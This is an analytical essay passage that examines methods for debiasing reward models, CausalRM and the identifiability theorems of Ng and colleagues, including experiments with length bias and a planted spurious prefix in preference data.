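CausalRM, the method of Yang and colleagues, uses no environment labels and trains on one preference dataset per task. A language model first turns the prompt and response into a long list of numbers. CausalRM compresses this list into two shorter ones, a "causal" part with 128 numbers and a "non-causal" part with 512. Training combines four aims:

- The reward depends only on the causal part and has to predict the raters' choices.
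- An adversarial network tries to predict the choices from the non-causal part, and the compression learns to defeat it.
- The two parts together must allow the model to reconstruct the original list.
- A penalty limits how much information each part carries.

Yang and colleagues compared CausalRM with a standard reward model and two other methods. GoalRM learns features that distinguish preferred responses from rejected ones, and InfoRM limits the information in a single list without splitting it. The table gives average accuracy on new pairs from the training source and on pairs from other sources:

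| Reward model | Mathematics, same source | Mathematics, other sources | Dialogue, same source | Dialogue, other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.9% | 83.0% | 70.6% | 59.7% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 82.2% | 71.1% | 60.7% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 82.5% | 70.8% | 59.8% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 85.6% | 72.3% | 62.3% |

The gains are modest but consistent across these averages, and they carry over to language models trained with the rewards. On mathematics problems from the training source, the language model trained with CausalRM gave the right final answer 74.0% of the time, compared with 72.5% for GoalRM and 67.8% for the standard reward model. InfoRM reached 48.0%, largely because its language model stopped giving answers in the required format.

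To test for length bias, Yang and colleagues sorted preferred mathematics solutions by length and computed the average reward at each length. The standard deviation of these averages was 0.03 for CausalRM, compared with 0.12 and 0.09 for two methods that the researchers had explicitly set up to ignore length.

I put less weight on this comparison than Yang and colleagues do. Solutions of different lengths are often for different problems, and preference labels do not identify differences in reward between prompts. A reward model might give long solutions lower scores because they answer harder problems. That would change the averages without affecting any choice between two solutions to the same problem. Comparing short and long correct solutions to the same problem would be more informative.

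### A prefix that predicts the label

In another test, Yang and colleagues planted a spurious feature in the HH-RLHF training data by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test data, they added it to 30% of both kinds of response. Compared with training on the original data, the standard reward model's average accuracy fell by 11.4 points and CausalRM's fell by 1.7 points, to 70.6%.

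This is an impressive result, but it cannot mean that CausalRM worked out from the labels that the prefix was spurious. In the altered training data, the preferred response alone has the prefix in 64% of pairs, and the rejected response alone has it in 4%. Where only one response has the prefix, raters therefore appear to prefer that response 94% of the time. Two different histories would produce exactly the same data:

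1. Raters ignored the prefix, and somebody added it after they had chosen.
2. The prefix was already there, and raters liked it so much that it added log(0.64/0.04), or about 2.8, to the log-odds of a response being chosen.

A reward model that predicts what raters want should ignore the prefix in the first history and reward it in the second. Since the texts and labels are identical, any training method treats both histories alike.

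CausalRM's objective does not favour the first history either. The prefix helps predict the labels, so the first aim pulls it into the causal part, and the adversarial network pushes it out of the non-causal part. The limits on information appear to matter more. When Yang and colleagues removed both limits, accuracy on the same test fell to 46.0%, which is below chance. But limiting information excludes a feature only if representing it takes a lot of information relative to the accuracy it adds, and this can also be true of a real cause.

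Yang and colleagues support CausalRM with an identifiability theorem. The theorem holds only if its premises of variability, invariance and sufficiency exclude at least one of the two histories, and we cannot tell from the training data whether they excluded the right one. We also cannot directly check which relations stay invariant when the source changes if we have only a single dataset without environment labels. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that recovering causal mechanisms from purely observational preferences remains an open problem, and they suggest controlled changes across several environments as one way to get stronger guarantees.

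They also ran an experiment that comes closer to a causal test, in which they changed the final answer in mathematics solutions. CausalRM's reward shifted more, and more consistently, than the rewards of the other models. This shows that its reward responds to the final answer, which ought to matter, but not that every other feature in the causal part belongs there.

A developer could tell the two histories apart by collecting new labels for pairs of responses that differ only in the prefix. Raters would choose the one with the prefix half the time in the first history and 94% of the time in the second.

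If the developer keeps the old labels but removes every prefix from the responses and adds it back at random, the prefix no longer predicts the labels. A reward model trained on these data will learn to ignore the prefix, whichever history is true. The developer may want that, but this imposes invariance without showing whether raters care about the prefix. Yang and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues (2024), who also augment preference data, in their case to remove features unrelated to the prompt.

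### What several raters could identify

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves two theorems that state more precisely what extra data would be enough. The first assumes that the developer has measured a surrogate for the bias, such as response length. It divides the hidden features of the text into those that are statistically independent of the surrogate and those that are not. If the probability of every event that depends on the second group differs between at least two values of the surrogate, the independent features are identifiable up to an invertible transformation.

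However, a feature can cause the reward and still be statistically dependent on the surrogate. In the first dataset of the earlier example with correctness and length, the longer response is correct in 90% of pairs. Correctness is therefore statistically dependent on length, and the theorem's definition counts it as spurious. A reward model trained only on the remaining features would lose correctness, the feature raters care about most.

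Using the dataset label itself as the surrogate doesn't help in this example either. In both datasets, half of the responses are correct and half are the longer response in their pair. The datasets differ only in how often these features occur together, which falls from 90% to 60%. Whichever feature is spurious, its own distribution is the same in both datasets, so the theorem's condition fails.

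The second theorem uses disagreement between raters instead of a surrogate. It assumes that one function turns every text into a common set of hidden features, and that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of some of them. A corresponding reward model would have a shared representation and a separate output, or head, for each rater. Ng and colleagues prove that the features every rater uses are then identifiable as a group, up to an invertible transformation. These are the right features to keep if, in addition, every rater uses all the legitimate features and no spurious feature influences every rater.

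The table applies this rule to four pairs of raters:

| First rater rewards | Second rater rewards | Features both use |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness and length | Correctness and confidence | Correctness |
| Correctness and length | Correctness and brevity | Correctness and length |
| Correctness and confidence | Correctness and confidence | Correctness and confidence |
| Correctness | Brevity | None |

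In the first row, we can identify the right answer from the disagreement. In the second, the rule keeps length because both raters use it, even though they respond to it in opposite ways. Separate heads would at least record the opposite signs. In the third row, confidence looks as legitimate as correctness. Ng and colleagues note that a spurious factor everyone relies on can't be distinguished from a true one. In the last row, the raters share no objective to recover, so the developer has to decide whose preferences the language model should follow.

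The theorem also requires the raters' weights to vary enough to span all the hidden features. With 20 features, this requires at least 20 raters with different weightings. If a developer treats each of two preference datasets as a single rater, the two sets of weights can span at most two features. Recording which rater supplied each label may therefore be more useful for this purpose than recording only which dataset it came from.

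Two gaps remain between the theorem and ordinary preference data. The theorem assumes that the developer observes each rater's reward as a noisy number, but most preference datasets record only which of two responses the rater chose. Ng and colleagues also focus their practical method and experiments on the first theorem, where someone has already named and measured the bias.
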